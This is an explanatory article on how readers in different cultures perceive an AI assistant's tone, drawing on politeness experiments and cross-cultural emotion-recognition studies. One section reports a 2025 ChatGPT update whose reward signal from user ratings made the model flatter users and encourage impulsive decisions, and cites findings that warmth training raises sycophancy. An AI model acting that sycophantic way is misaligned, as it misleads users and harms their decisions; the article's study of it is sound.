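# Cultural variation in how people read an AI assistant's tone and character

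## What it means to read an assistant's tone

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are chat programs built on large language models, which learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Their developers decide, within limits, how friendly, formal or blunt the assistants sound. They base those decisions partly on evidence from people who rate replies or pick the one they prefer. These raters may live in only a handful of countries, although the assistants have users almost everywhere. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have studied whether different groups of people judge tone in the same way, though most of this research was not about AI.

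Suppose a user asks an assistant what it thinks of a plan to start a coffee subscription with a bank loan. It could reply:

> You assume that 40 per cent of trial customers will subscribe, but nothing supports that. At 10 per cent, you run out of money in month seven. I would run a paid trial before borrowing.

Or it could reply:

> You've clearly put real work into this. The assumption that 40 per cent of trial customers will subscribe may deserve a second look, as I couldn't find support for it. At 10 per cent, money might get tight around month seven, so perhaps a small paid trial would be worth considering before you borrow.

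The two versions give nearly the same advice, but a reader may take different things from them, starting with the assistant's apparent intent. The blunt version can come across as contempt, or as respect for a busy adult. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) tested a similar contrast on 158 people in the United States. Participants told a chatbot about a plan that went against good advice, such as a fast-food dinner after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and the chatbot corrected them. On a scale from 1 to 7, anger averaged 2.45 after direct corrections and 1.73 after polite ones, and the sense of a threat to one's freedom averaged 2.75 against 2.00. Participants also found the polite corrections more persuasive (3.44 against 2.62), though some described them as boring. Average anger was well below the midpoint of the scale even after direct corrections. The polite messages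 also often included a reason ("it could be a healthier option for you") that the direct ones lacked, so wording may not explain the whole gap in persuasion.

Bluntness can make an adviser seem more competent. Amabile (1983), in *Brilliant but Cruel*, found that readers judged negative reviewers more intelligent and expert than positive ones, but less likeable, even when independent judges thought the positive review was better. The reviews differed in verdict as well as tone, so the result applies only loosely to two replies with the same verdict. Cushioning criticism seems mainly to improve impressions other than competence. *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025) found that adding an AI-written positive summary to critical feedback made recipients think the feedback and the reviewer fairer, but did not make the feedback seem more useful or the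 reviewer more expert.

Tone can also affect how a reader judges the plan itself. The cushioned reply changes "you run out of money" to "money might get tight", and a reader could reasonably conclude that the problem is minor. In *The Risk of Polite Misunderstandings*, Bonnefon, Feeney and De Neys (2011) reviewed evidence that politeness takes mental effort to decode and leaves people unsure what the speaker means, which can be dangerous during a flight or a medical consultation. The stakes are lower with a bank loan, but they still matter. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has favoured frankness, at least in its stated aims. In 2025, The Decoder reported, it said it wanted its models to act like a "firm sounding board" and not to dole out praise.

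### Tone, character, warmth and harshness

Tone here means the attitude towards the reader that a reply conveys through its wording, form or voice, apart from its content. Published definitions vary. *Human-Centered AI Communication in Co-Creativity* (2025) ties tone to whether a message conveys positive emotional intent, and lists politeness, warmth, friendliness and "cultural alignment" among the influences on it. Including cultural alignment complicates comparisons between cultures, because if fit with local norms is already part of the tone, researchers cannot ask whether the same tone suits readers in one place and irritates them in another.

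Character means the stable traits that users infer from an assistant's behaviour over many replies. One curt answer is a matter of tone, but after a month of curt answers, a user will have decided that the assistant is honest, or rude. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published its "vision for Claude's character" in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Users may still infer a different character from the one a developer wants.

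According to the stereotype content model in social psychology, people judge each other mainly on warmth, meaning whether the other person intends to help or harm, and competence, meaning whether they are able to do so. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) adapts the first dimension to AI. It defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, as signalled by trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability.

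On this definition, warmth depends on what the reader infers, so the same sentences can be warm to one person and not to another. Training a model, though, requires choosing specific sentences. Ibrahim and colleagues had replies rewritten with expressions of empathy, inclusive pronouns such as "we", validating language and an informal register, and confirmed that human raters found the results warmer. The first three features seem fairly safe, but informality is more doubtful. A reader who expects a stranger to keep some distance might infer less good intent from a chatty reply, which would make it less warm to that reader.

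Harshness is how far readers find a reply cold, rude or needlessly severe. It is more than a lack of warmth, since a train timetable has no warmth but doesn't seem harsh. It also differs from directness, which is how far the words state the intended meaning instead of leaving the reader to infer it. "At 10 per cent you run out of money in month seven" is very direct, but whether it is harsh depends on the reader. Experiments often vary the two together. For a comparison with their warm models, Ibrahim and colleagues also trained "cold" ones on replies that were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. This was a sensible control for their purpose, but it cannot show which of the three traits a reader minds.

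### Four questions in place of one

People can agree about a reply in one respect and disagree in another, so the question of whether judgements of tone generalise across cultures is too broad to answer as a whole. It helps to split it into four questions.

1. **Recognition.** Do readers recognise the same attitude? "One thing that may deserve a second look" is a criticism, and some readers will not notice it.
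2. **Strength.** Do they find the attitude equally strong? Two people may both hear impatience in "Nothing supports that", one faintly and the other as a slap.
3. **Approval.** Do they like it equally? Readers who agree that a reply is very blunt can still disagree about whether an adviser should be.
4. **Effect.** Does it change trust and use in the same way?

People can rate a chatbot poorly and still be influenced by it. *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 360 people talked with chatbots that asked for charitable donations. People who talked with a pessimistic chatbot trusted it less and thought it less competent, yet tended to give more. The chatbots' overall personality made no difference to decisions, so this is weak evidence that pessimism increases donations, but it is a reason to be careful about inferring a chatbot's influence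 from its ratings.

An assistant's warmth and competence can affect people's impressions of it in different ways. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, prompted a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in every combination, and had 58 people rate it on seven-point scales. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by about 2.3 points, while the same step in warmth raised it by about 0.6. Warmth raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, while competence had no clear effect on them. So a warmer assistant may seem much more human but only slightly more reliable. The participants in the wider study were native English speakers with an average age of 20.7, recruited in and around a Los Angeles university, so the result may well differ elsewhere.

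Some differences between countries should not change what a developer does. Invented approval ratings, from 1 to 7, for the two replies about the coffee business can illustrate this.

| Case | Reply | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same order, different levels | Blunt | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| | Cushioned | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Order reversed | Blunt | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| | Cushioned | 5.5 | 4.5 |

In the first case, raters in country B give every reply one point less. They may like the assistant less, or they may rate everything more strictly. Either way, the choice between the two replies stays the same, because both lose one point and the cushioned reply still scores 1.5 points higher in each country.

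In the second case the cushioned reply is rated 1.5 higher than the other in country A and 1.0 lower in country B, so no single reply is best for both. A developer who pools all the ratings will still get a result, but it will depend on the mix of raters. With these numbers the cushioned reply has the higher average whenever more than 40 per cent of the raters come from country A, whereas in the first case the mix could not change the result.

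Levels do matter for other decisions, such as whether the assistant is good enough to launch in country B. The size of the gap also matters if the better-liked reply has a drawback. Warmth may have one, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warmer made them less accurate.

### Culture, country and language

Labeling groups by country obscures the difference between culture, country and language. Culture means shared norms, country means where someone lives, and language means the medium of the conversation. Studies often use country or language to stand for culture because both are easier to record than norms.

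British and American readers can understand the same words differently. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) gave 23 people in the United Kingdom and 26 in the United States short scenes in which someone called something "quite difficult" or "very helpful", and asked how difficult or helpful the speaker found it. British readers took "quite" as weaker and "very" as stronger than American readers did, each by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference for "quite" appeared only with negative words. An assistant that calls a loan "quite risky" is therefore probably giving British users a milder warning than American users.

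To test whether British manners explained the difference, Machino and colleagues ran a second experiment in which a narrator made the statement instead of a character in the scene, so nobody had a reason to be polite. The gap for "very" closed, but the gap for "quite" remained. At least part of the difference seems to come from what "quite" literally means in British and American English. The samples are small (39 people in the second experiment), so the exact sizes of the gaps deserve little weight.

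The opposite mismatch is just as common. Someone in Mumbai may write to an assistant in English at work and in Hindi at home, without becoming a different person with different norms on the way. The assistant sees only the language. And it may bring norms of its own: according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the research field, politeness is specific to cultures, while models trained mostly on English text tend to default to direct, Anglophone habits. An assistant can then have the polite forms of a language right and still misjudge what is appropriate. (Given the trouble with "quite", even "Anglophone" covers more than one set of habits.)

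Variation within a country can make its average a poor guide to individuals. *Human-Centered AI Communication in Co-Creativity* links the tone that works best to age, gender and cultural background, and individuals vary a good deal beyond that. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, conducted in one country, anger at the direct chatbot had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Suppose two countries with that much internal spread differed by 0.3 points on average. A large enough survey would easily detect the difference. But if one person were picked at random from each country, the person from the angrier country would be the angrier of the two only about 58 times in 100, assuming roughly bell-shaped ratings. A developer who set the tone by country on such evidence would choose the wrong tone for a great many people.

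### How ratings shape an assistant

Ratings are used in both training and testing, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes both stages for ChatGPT. The company first trains a model on example replies written by people or other models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. Before release, staff run automated tests and spend time with the model in what they call "vibe checks". A small share of users also gets the new version in an A/B test, which compares it with the old one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

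An OpenAI update in April 2025 showed how strongly user feedback can influence a model. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company believes that the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had kept such behaviour in check. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the A/B test looked good and users seemed to like it. OpenAI had failed to separate whether users liked the model from how it affected them, a mistake that can happen without any cultural differences between users.

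Anthropic also collects human preferences. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 describes workers, hired through data work platforms, whose tasks to improve its models include "preference selection". The short section on these workers gives no breakdown by country. But much of the testing now uses model judges, which are language models that rate text in place of people. For the same system card, two models probed Claude Opus 5 in about 3,200 simulated sessions, and a third scored the transcripts on several dozen dimensions, including condescension. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing one model with another.

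OpenAI has a similar test for its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, including their personality and tone. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a model judge that scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median is 6 or 7. The judge uses a short rubric for each of 596 prompts, and the researchers checked the rubrics against human labels.

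A model's scores for tone therefore still depend on how people read tone, through the model's training and through the few people who write and check its instructions. If those people hear condescension where users in another country hear ordinary courtesy, more test sessions will not reveal the difference. Pooled user data can also hide differences between countries. OpenAI describes its A/B results as aggregate metrics. With the reversed ratings in the table, and most of the test users in country A, the aggregate would favour the cushioned reply, and country B's opposite preference would only reduce the margin somewhat.

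## Experiments on recognising emotion across cultures

Before users can like or dislike an assistant's tone, they have to recognise it. Psychologists have studied how people recognise emotion across cultures since the 1960s, though mostly with faces and voices rather than written text. In the standard experiment, people from two groups are recorded expressing a set of emotions. Judges from both groups then choose, from a short list, the emotion they think each person is expressing. An answer counts as correct if it matches the emotion the person was trying to show, or was recalling, at the time.

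Researchers say people have an in-group advantage when they recognise emotions better in expressions from their own group. If tone in text works the same way, Americans will find it easier than anyone else to read the tone of an assistant that learned to write mainly from American text.

### The universality dispute

The American psychologist Paul Ekman and his colleagues showed photographs of faces to people in literate and preliterate societies, who largely agreed on which emotion each face showed. Ekman defended the universalist view that people everywhere recognise the expressions of a few basic emotions, such as anger, fear and happiness. His critics mostly accept that people score better than chance, but they dispute what the scores mean.

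The psychologist James Russell objected to the list of answers that judges choose from. *American-Japanese cultural differences in judgements of emotional expressions of different intensities* (Matsumoto, Consolacion and colleagues, 2002) summarises his argument that judges may perceive only how pleasant and how agitated a face looks, and then pick whichever word fits. Happiness is usually the only clearly pleasant emotion on the list, so a judge who can only tell pleasant from unpleasant will get every happy face right. The near-perfect scores for happiness that are common in these experiments are therefore weak evidence that people recognise happiness in particular.

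Answer habits can also distort the scores. A judge who says "anger" whenever in doubt will do well on angry faces without being good at recognising anger. Many researchers therefore use the unbiased hit rate, which Reyes, Segal and Moulson (2018), in *An investigation of the effect of race-based social categorization on adults' recognition*, define as A² / (B × C), where A is the number of correct answers for an emotion, B is the number of times the judge saw that emotion, and C is the number of times the judge gave that answer. Someone who sees 10 angry faces and gets 8 right, but says "anger" 20 times, scores 64/200, or 0.32, whereas the simple proportion correct would be 0.80. Even when judging other Canadians, the 80 Canadians in the experiment by Reyes and colleagues scored only 0.20 on fearful faces, which they most often called surprised, compared with 0.86 on happy ones.

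Correcting for judges' answering habits doesn't remove the hint they get from a list of emotions. Cosme, Tavares and colleagues (2021), in *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition*, describe an experiment that didn't use a list. Maria Gendron, Lisa Feldman Barrett and their colleagues played English speakers' wordless sounds to the Himba, a semi-nomadic people in Namibia, and asked them to name the emotions in their own words. The Himba did better than chance only for amusement, while Americans did so for all nine emotions. Gendron and Barrett hold that listeners mainly hear whether a sound is pleasant, and infer the specific emotion from context and learned concepts. Cosme and colleagues suspect that differences in schooling and language explain part of the gap. They also cite an experiment by Disa Sauter and colleagues in which English and Himba listeners, given a sentence of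 context and a choice of answers, recognised six emotions in sounds made by the other group.

Universalists can reply that judges rarely want an answer other than the listed emotions. When Matsumoto and colleagues added "no emotion" and "other" as options, judges chose each only about 4 per cent of the time. I would not put much weight on this, because someone who has been given a plausible word has little reason to look for a better one.

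Both sides can accept that people from very different societies can often tell pleasant expressions from unpleasant ones. The evidence for finer distinctions is weaker, and an assistant's tone often depends on fine distinctions, such as the one between concern and condescension.

### How large is the in-group advantage?

*On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition* (Elfenbein and Ambady, 2002) is a meta-analysis of 97 studies. People recognised emotions across cultures at rates above chance, but were on average 9.3 percentage points more accurate when judging members of their own group. This advantage was smaller between groups with more contact, such as those living in the same country. Members of majority groups were worse at judging minorities than minorities were at judging them, which also suggests that exposure matters.

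*Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (Laukka and Elfenbein, 2021) combined 37 studies of how people recognise emotion in voices, with speakers from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. Listeners did better than chance with speakers from other cultures, and better still with speakers from their own. This in-group advantage was larger when the speaker's and listener's cultures were further apart on Hofstede's dimensions, which score countries on traits such as individualism.

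In *Methodological Requirements to Test a Possible In-Group Advantage in Judging Emotions*, Matsumoto (2002) argued that most of the studies behind the 9.3 points could not show an in-group advantage. Of the 97 studies, 66 had shown one set of expressions to several groups of judges. Only 21 had a balanced design, in which each group judges both its own expressions and the other group's. As an example of the problem, the table gives the percentage of judges who recognised fear in a set of posed photographs that Matsumoto helped to create.

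| Fearful faces | American judges | Japanese judges |
|---|---|---|
| White | 72 | 32 |
| Japanese | 83 | 44 |

The Americans gave the expected answer more often for both sets of faces. They led by 40 points on the white faces and by nearly as much on the Japanese faces, so a researcher who had used only the white faces might well have mistaken the gap for an in-group advantage.

An in-group advantage is an interaction, meaning that the gap between the two groups of judges depends on whose expressions they are judging. One way to measure it is to average the two scores for judges viewing their own group and subtract the average of the other two. Here the averages are about 58 and 57 per cent, and the unrounded difference is less than one percentage point.

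An in-group advantage can exist even when one group is more accurate overall. In the experiment by Sauter and colleagues, English listeners outperformed the Himba on both sets of sounds, yet each group did better with its own. Separating these two effects required both sets. Cosme and colleagues matched listeners in Portugal and Guinea-Bissau on language and education, and found the Portuguese more accurate by about 1.8 standard deviations. But all the voices were Portuguese, so the gap could reflect familiarity with the voices or general skill at the task.

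When Matsumoto kept only the balanced studies, the average advantage fell from 9.3 points to 3.0, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from -2 to 9. That range includes both no advantage and one almost as large as the original estimate. Elfenbein and Ambady had found no sign that study design affected the size of the advantage.

Matsumoto also wanted the expressions from both groups to use the same facial muscles at the same strength. This makes for a clean comparison, but if Japanese and American people show fear slightly differently, matching the photographs removes the difference that might have caused an in-group advantage. Matsumoto acknowledged this possibility in a footnote.

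### A large balanced experiment

In *Testing the Ingroup Advantage in Emotion Perception from Dynamic Posed and Spontaneous Expressions*, Cong, Yurdum and colleagues (2025) let the expressions vary naturally and kept the design balanced. They chose their sample size to detect an ingroup advantage of about 9 points, and the final sample had 738 Chinese and 762 Dutch judges.

The people in the videos were also Chinese and Dutch. For the spontaneous clips, they recalled events that had made them feel anger, disgust, fear, sadness, joy, compassion, love or pride, and later chose the few seconds that best captured each feeling. For the posed clips, the same people showed each emotion on request, without speaking. Every judge watched 64 silent clips, covering both countries, both types of clip and all eight emotions, and picked an emotion for each from a list of the eight. Random guessing would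 be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Clips | Chinese judges (% correct) | Dutch judges (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Posed, Chinese | 34 | 36 |
| Posed, Dutch | 28 | 34 |
| Spontaneous, Chinese | 25 | 25 |
| Spontaneous, Dutch | 22 | 24 |

Cong and colleagues predicted that each group would have an advantage in recognising its own expressions, but they found no such mutual advantage for either type of clip. The Dutch judges did better than the Chinese judges on posed clips from both countries, and both groups found the Chinese posed clips easier. On the spontaneous clips, the Dutch judges did slightly better than the Chinese judges with Dutch faces, and the two groups did equally well with Chinese faces. If the researchers had used only Dutch clips or only Chinese judges, they would have appeared to find an in-group advantage.

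Whether this result shows no in-group advantage depends on how the advantage is defined. By the subtraction used for the fear photographs, judges of the posed clips averaged 34 per cent on their own group and 32 on the other. That interaction was statistically significant, while the one for spontaneous clips, about one point, fell just short. So there may be a small in-group advantage hidden by the other differences, but it is far below 9 points. Whether a clip was posed made a much bigger difference, with judges averaging about 33 per cent on posed clips and 24 on spontaneous ones.

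The scores for joy show how judges' answer habits can produce a cultural difference in accuracy. Chinese judges correctly labelled 77 per cent of the posed Dutch clips of joy, compared with 67 per cent for Dutch judges. But the Chinese judges also answered "joy" for more than half of the Dutch clips of love and pride. The unbiased hit rate, which corrects for overuse of a label, is about 0.23 for both groups when calculated from the pooled answers.

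Cong and colleagues offer another reason the list may favour Dutch judges. Earlier research suggests that East Asian viewers more often see several emotions in one face and expect a gap between what people show and what they feel. A task that allows only one emotion per face penalises this way of reading faces, even though it may be sensible in daily life.

The result for silent faces may not apply to voices. Matsumoto had already noted that the four balanced studies with the strongest interactions all included voices. Zhang and Pell (2022), in *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, found a large mutual advantage when they played emotional nonsense sentences, such as "I nestered the flugs", to 24 Canadians and 23 Chinese people living in Montreal. The Canadians had an unbiased hit rate of 0.77 for English and 0.53 for Mandarin, and the Chinese listeners had 0.78 for Mandarin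 and 0.62 for English. Both groups did worse with Hindi, where the Canadians scored 0.40 and the Chinese listeners 0.44.

This experiment probably overstates native listeners' advantage in ordinary speech. Zhang and Pell picked the recordings that native listeners had recognised best in earlier tests, which favours native listeners. The sentences were also meaningless, so foreign listeners had no help from the words. Still, the gap averages about 20 points, and I doubt that these two choices explain all of it.

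### Dialects or motivation?

Elfenbein and Ambady explain the in-group advantage with dialect theory. They propose that people everywhere share a basic language of emotional expression, but each culture has its own dialect, and people read the familiar one more accurately. The rival explanation is that people are motivated to try harder to understand people they see as members of their own group.

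Some of the best evidence for dialects comes from an experiment in Canada and Gabon, which Sauter (2013) describes in *The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage*. Elfenbein and colleagues measured the facial muscles that people in each country used, and found a larger in-group advantage for the emotions that the two groups expressed more differently. In *Hemifacial differences in the in-group advantage in emotion recognition*, Elfenbein, Mandal and colleagues (2004) built whole faces from only the left or only the right halves of photographs. Judges from the United States, India and Japan showed a larger in-group advantage with the left-half faces. Simple favouritism towards one's own group would not predict that difference, since both versions show the same people.

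Experiments also support the motivational account. Sauter describes one in which basketball players and other people judged the same kind of faces, and their accuracy depended partly on whether they believed the person shown played basketball. In another, participants recognised emotions better in the faces of people who they were told shared their personality type, although the researchers had made up the test results. These groups had no emotional dialects of their own, so dialects cannot explain the effect.

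Sauter tested the two accounts against each other using laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds of positive emotions. In her first experiment, 30 Dutch students recognised Dutch sounds better than Namibian ones and about as well as British ones. They could not reliably tell where the sounds came from, and those who were better at telling did not have a larger advantage with Dutch sounds. In the second, she told Dutch listeners that a set of sounds was Dutch or foreign, although each set was a mixture. The sounds' actual origin affected recognition, but the listeners' beliefs about it did not.

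Since all the listeners were Dutch, the Namibian sounds could have been harder for everyone. That weakens the case for a dialect, but not the finding that a false label made no difference. In a study of faces by Reyes and colleagues, the South Asian and white participants had all grown up in Canada, and neither group was better at reading its own, so sharing a person's race does not seem to be enough to make their face easier to read.

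I think dialects better explain differences between countries, though motivation can also contribute when group membership is obvious and matters to people. If listeners misread a voice assistant because of dialect, the developer has to change the voice, but if the cause is motivation, changing what listeners believe about the speaker might help.

### How strong an expression seems

People who agree that a face is angry may still disagree about how angry it is. In *American-Japanese Cultural Differences in Judgements of Expression Intensity and Subjective Experience* (1999), Matsumoto, Kasri and Kooken pointed out that earlier experiments had not clearly separated how strong an expression is from how strongly the person feels the emotion. They asked 128 Americans and 80 Japanese people to rate both in photographs of strong expressions. The Americans rated the expression higher than the feeling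 for every emotion, while the Japanese mostly rated the two about the same.

Matsumoto, Consolacion and colleagues used computer morphing to vary the strength of facial expressions and showed the faces to 138 Americans and 137 Japanese people. When the expressions were strong, 65 per cent of the Americans thought the person felt less than they showed. When the expressions were weak, 61 per cent of the Japanese participants thought the person felt more than they showed.

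A natural explanation is that viewers correct for display rules, the norms people learn about which emotions to show and when. Someone who expects others to hold back will infer more feeling from a faint frown. Matsumoto, Choi and colleagues (2018), in *Culture, Display Rules, and Emotion Judgments*, measured these norms directly and found that they accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in cultural differences in the ratings. This statistical link cannot establish that the norms caused the judgements.

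Translation can also affect ratings of how strong an emotion is. In *American-Japanese Cultural Difference in Intensity Ratings*, Matsumoto and Ekman (1989) noted that if the Japanese translation of "anger" implied a stronger emotion than the English word, Japanese judges would give lower ratings for anger even if they saw the same amount of it as Americans. The same could happen with a translated question about whether an assistant is "rude". The later experiments reduce this problem by comparing two ratings by the same person.

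The pattern for faces may not hold for voices. Zhang and Pell asked Canadian and Chinese listeners the same two questions, and both groups tended to think that speakers felt more anger and fear than their voices conveyed. The results may differ from those for faces because speech works differently, or because the experiment compared different countries and used a much smaller sample. It is too early to assume that East Asian users will infer hidden displeasure from a mildly worded reply.

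### Tone of voice against the words

Spoken words and tone of voice can conflict, as when someone says "wonderful" in a bitter voice. Ishii, Reyes and Kitayama (2003), in *Spontaneous Attention to Word Content Versus Emotional Tone*, tested whether people find the words or the tone harder to ignore. Listeners heard pleasant and unpleasant words spoken in pleasant and unpleasant tones, and had to judge either the meaning or the tone while ignoring the other. If a conflict between them slows listeners down or causes errors, listeners must be taking in the part they are trying to ignore.

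American listeners had more trouble ignoring a word's meaning, while Japanese listeners had more trouble ignoring the tone of voice. People in the Philippines who spoke both Tagalog and English had more trouble ignoring the tone of voice in either language, which suggests that the habit comes more from culture than from the language they were hearing. The task used single words outside any conversation, so it measures what people notice first, not what they eventually conclude.

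### From voices to written replies

These findings apply fairly directly to assistants that speak. A synthetic voice is trained on recordings of particular people, and may reproduce their emotional dialect along with their accent. A developer could test for this with a balanced design, in which listeners in two countries judge voices trained on speech from each. The test should use real replies, because meaningful words may compensate for an unfamiliar voice. Elfenbein and Ambady concluded that extra channels of information can reduce cultural differences. But words may help some listeners less than others. If the results of Ishii and colleagues hold for whole conversations, a kind sentence in a flat voice will put off Japanese listeners more than American ones.

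The experiments are only an analogy for written replies, because text has no face or voice and readers have to infer the attitude from wording and form. There may well be dialects of wording, since British and American readers differ over how strong "quite" is. But the effect sizes for faces and voices do not predict those for text.

A language model also has no native group. It learned from text by people in many countries, in very unequal amounts, so nobody can say in advance which readers are its in-group. There is no obvious right answer to score readers against, either. Cong and colleagues knew which emotion each person had tried to express, and asked those people how strongly they had felt it. With a model, researchers can check whether readers perceive the tone it was instructed to use, or whether readers agree with one another, but the two measures could give different results.

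A study that tested whether an assistant's tone is understood across cultures by comparing scores from raters in ten countries would have the unbalanced design that Matsumoto criticised, in which many groups judge one set of expressions. If Japanese raters miss the criticism in a reply more often than American raters do, the assistant may be writing in an American way, or the Japanese raters may find the task harder whoever wrote the text. Adding replies by Japanese and American writers, with the same intended attitudes, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

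## Surveys of which feelings people show and value

Readers who recognise the same tone may not approve of it equally. Psychologists have studied these differences by asking people which emotions they think they should show, which ones they would like to feel, and how they judge others who show them. Students completed many of the questionnaires.

### Display rules

Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced the idea of display rules, the learned norms about showing emotion, in 1969. Matsumoto's *Culture and Emotional Expression* lists six things a person can do with a feeling: show it as it is, show less of it, show more of it, show nothing, mask it with a different expression, or qualify it by adding an expression that comments on it. For example, a waiter who smiles at an insult is masking anger, and a manager who smiles slightly while telling someone off is qualifying it.

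In a classic experiment, 50 American and Japanese students watched unpleasant films, including one of sinus surgery, while a hidden camera recorded their faces. When they watched alone, the two groups reacted similarly, and the frequencies of their different emotional expressions correlated at 0.88. With an experimenter in the room, the Japanese students smiled more than the Americans. The usual explanation is that they had learned to hide negative feelings in front of someone of higher status.

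The experiment recorded facial expressions, not display rules, so this explanation was partly a guess. *The cultural shaping of emotion* (Tsai, 2013) recounts that Ekman and his colleagues also used display rules to explain why 95 per cent of Americans but only 69 per cent of Sumatrans matched a smile with happiness. That is harder to justify, because a norm about showing emotion doesn't directly explain how people read it. *A Half-Century Assessment of the Study of Culture and Emotion* (Matsumoto and Wilson, 2022) reports that researchers often cited the concept but did no further cross-cultural work on it until the 1990s. A later experiment that Matsumoto describes found the same effect of status, but participants with collectivist values, which give priority to the group, masked positive as well as negative feelings in front of a high-status experimenter.

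Display rules depend heavily on the audience. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Cultural display rules* summarises a 1990 study in which Americans found negative emotions more acceptable in close relationships, while Japanese participants found them more appropriate towards outsiders or people of lower status. *Children's Self-Regulation in Cultural Contexts* describes a study in which Iranian children tended to mask their emotions more than Dutch children did in front of family, but less often in front of peers. Researchers who asked only about family or only about peers would have reached opposite conclusions about which group is more reserved.

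Some rules about showing feelings may be the same nearly everywhere. Matsumoto and a colleague photographed judo medallists from many countries at the 2004 Olympics. None of the silver medallists smiled when they lost the final, but 54 of the 56 athletes at the medal ceremonies smiled when they received their medals. The researchers found no differences between regions. Matsumoto suggests that the athletes were following a shared rule about being a good loser.

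### What people in 32 countries think they should show

Comparing many countries required a standard questionnaire. *Development and Validation of a Measure of Display Rule Knowledge* (Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues, 2005) introduced one, the Display Rule Assessment Inventory. Respondents say what a person should do when feeling a given emotion towards a given person in a given setting. The inventory covers five options: showing the emotion, softening it, exaggerating it, qualifying it and masking it.

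Matsumoto, Yoo and colleagues (2008), in *Mapping expressive differences around the world*, gave this questionnaire to more than 5,000 people in 32 countries. Across countries, people thought that emotions need some control and that they should express more to members of their own groups than to outsiders. People in individualist countries, where personal goals tend to come before those of the group, endorsed more expression overall. Countries also differed in their norms for particular emotions, and these differences depended on whether the other person belonged to one's own group.

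In a chart in Matsumoto's chapter, the national averages run from about 0.4 to a little over 0.5 on an index of how much expression people endorse. Canada and Zimbabwe are near the top and Hong Kong and Indonesia near the bottom. Japan is close to Germany, so the chart gives little support to a simple contrast between a reserved East and an expressive West.

Other research supports the link with individualism. *Emotion displays in media* cites a meta-analysis of 190 studies from 29 countries, which found that individualist countries allow more emotional expression, as do more democratic and stable ones. The meta-analysis did not confirm the hypothesis that people allow more negative emotion in countries with little tolerance for ambiguity.

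### What people report doing

Yeung, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Is Societal Progress Muting the Expressivity of Negative Emotions?*, object that the 32-country survey asked what people should do, which may differ from what respondents do themselves. They instead used data from 12,549 people, mostly students, in 48 nations, who rated how often they felt each of 30 emotions and how often they expressed it. The difference between the two ratings shows how much people hold back.

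In every nation, people expressed negative emotions less often than they felt them. The gap averaged 0.60 standard deviations, ranging from 0.13 in Ghana to 1.16 in Switzerland. For positive emotions, the average gap was 0.24. The United States (0.55) and Japan (0.57) had almost the same gap for negative emotions, but for positive emotions it was 0.07 in the United States and 0.43 in Japan. These figures fit the stereotype of Japanese reserve better for positive emotions than for negative ones.

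Social development predicted how much people held back negative emotions, but individualism did not. Trust between people, the quality of government and the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, each accounted for about a quarter of the differences between nations. When Yeung and colleagues repeated the analysis with 65 nations, each accounted for 14 to 22 per cent. Yeung and colleagues suggest that people have less need to show anger where institutions work. For example, a person treated badly by a public office can file a complaint instead of making a scene. The data are correlations between nations, so they cannot establish that this is the reason.

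The result seems to conflict with the meta-analysis, in which stable democracies allowed more expression. But people in a stable democracy may approve of showing anger and still keep most of their own to themselves. Surveys used to set an assistant's tone can therefore rank the same countries differently depending on whether they measure what people find acceptable or what people do.

Country is also a weak guide to individuals. The averages, gaps and correlations that Yeung and colleagues report allow a rough estimate for how often people say they express negative emotions. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation is about 0.4 points across national averages and about 1.1 points among individuals within a nation. Country would then explain only about a tenth of the variation between people, and some of that may come from different habits in using rating scales. The share could be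 larger or smaller for norms about showing emotions.

### Expressions on film and on request

Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 studies that observed faces directly instead of relying on questionnaires. In *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, they concluded that spontaneous expressions are largely the same across cultures, while posed ones vary more.

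The evidence is more mixed than that summary suggests. In the review's table, 14 of the studies found cultural differences and seven did not. All four studies that used only posed expressions found differences, compared with eight of the 14 that used only spontaneous ones. But there were only four posed-only studies, and they are an odd mix. One compared children in Paris with children on the French Riviera, and another had only Japanese participants.

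Two of the studies used the same 84 Olympic judo athletes and came to different conclusions. The athletes' first reactions to winning or losing were similar across cultures. Afterwards, those from individualist countries expressed their emotions more, while those from collectivist countries masked them more. *The Psychologist* reported that this adjustment usually began within one or two seconds. The timing of the photographs can therefore affect whether a study finds a cultural difference.

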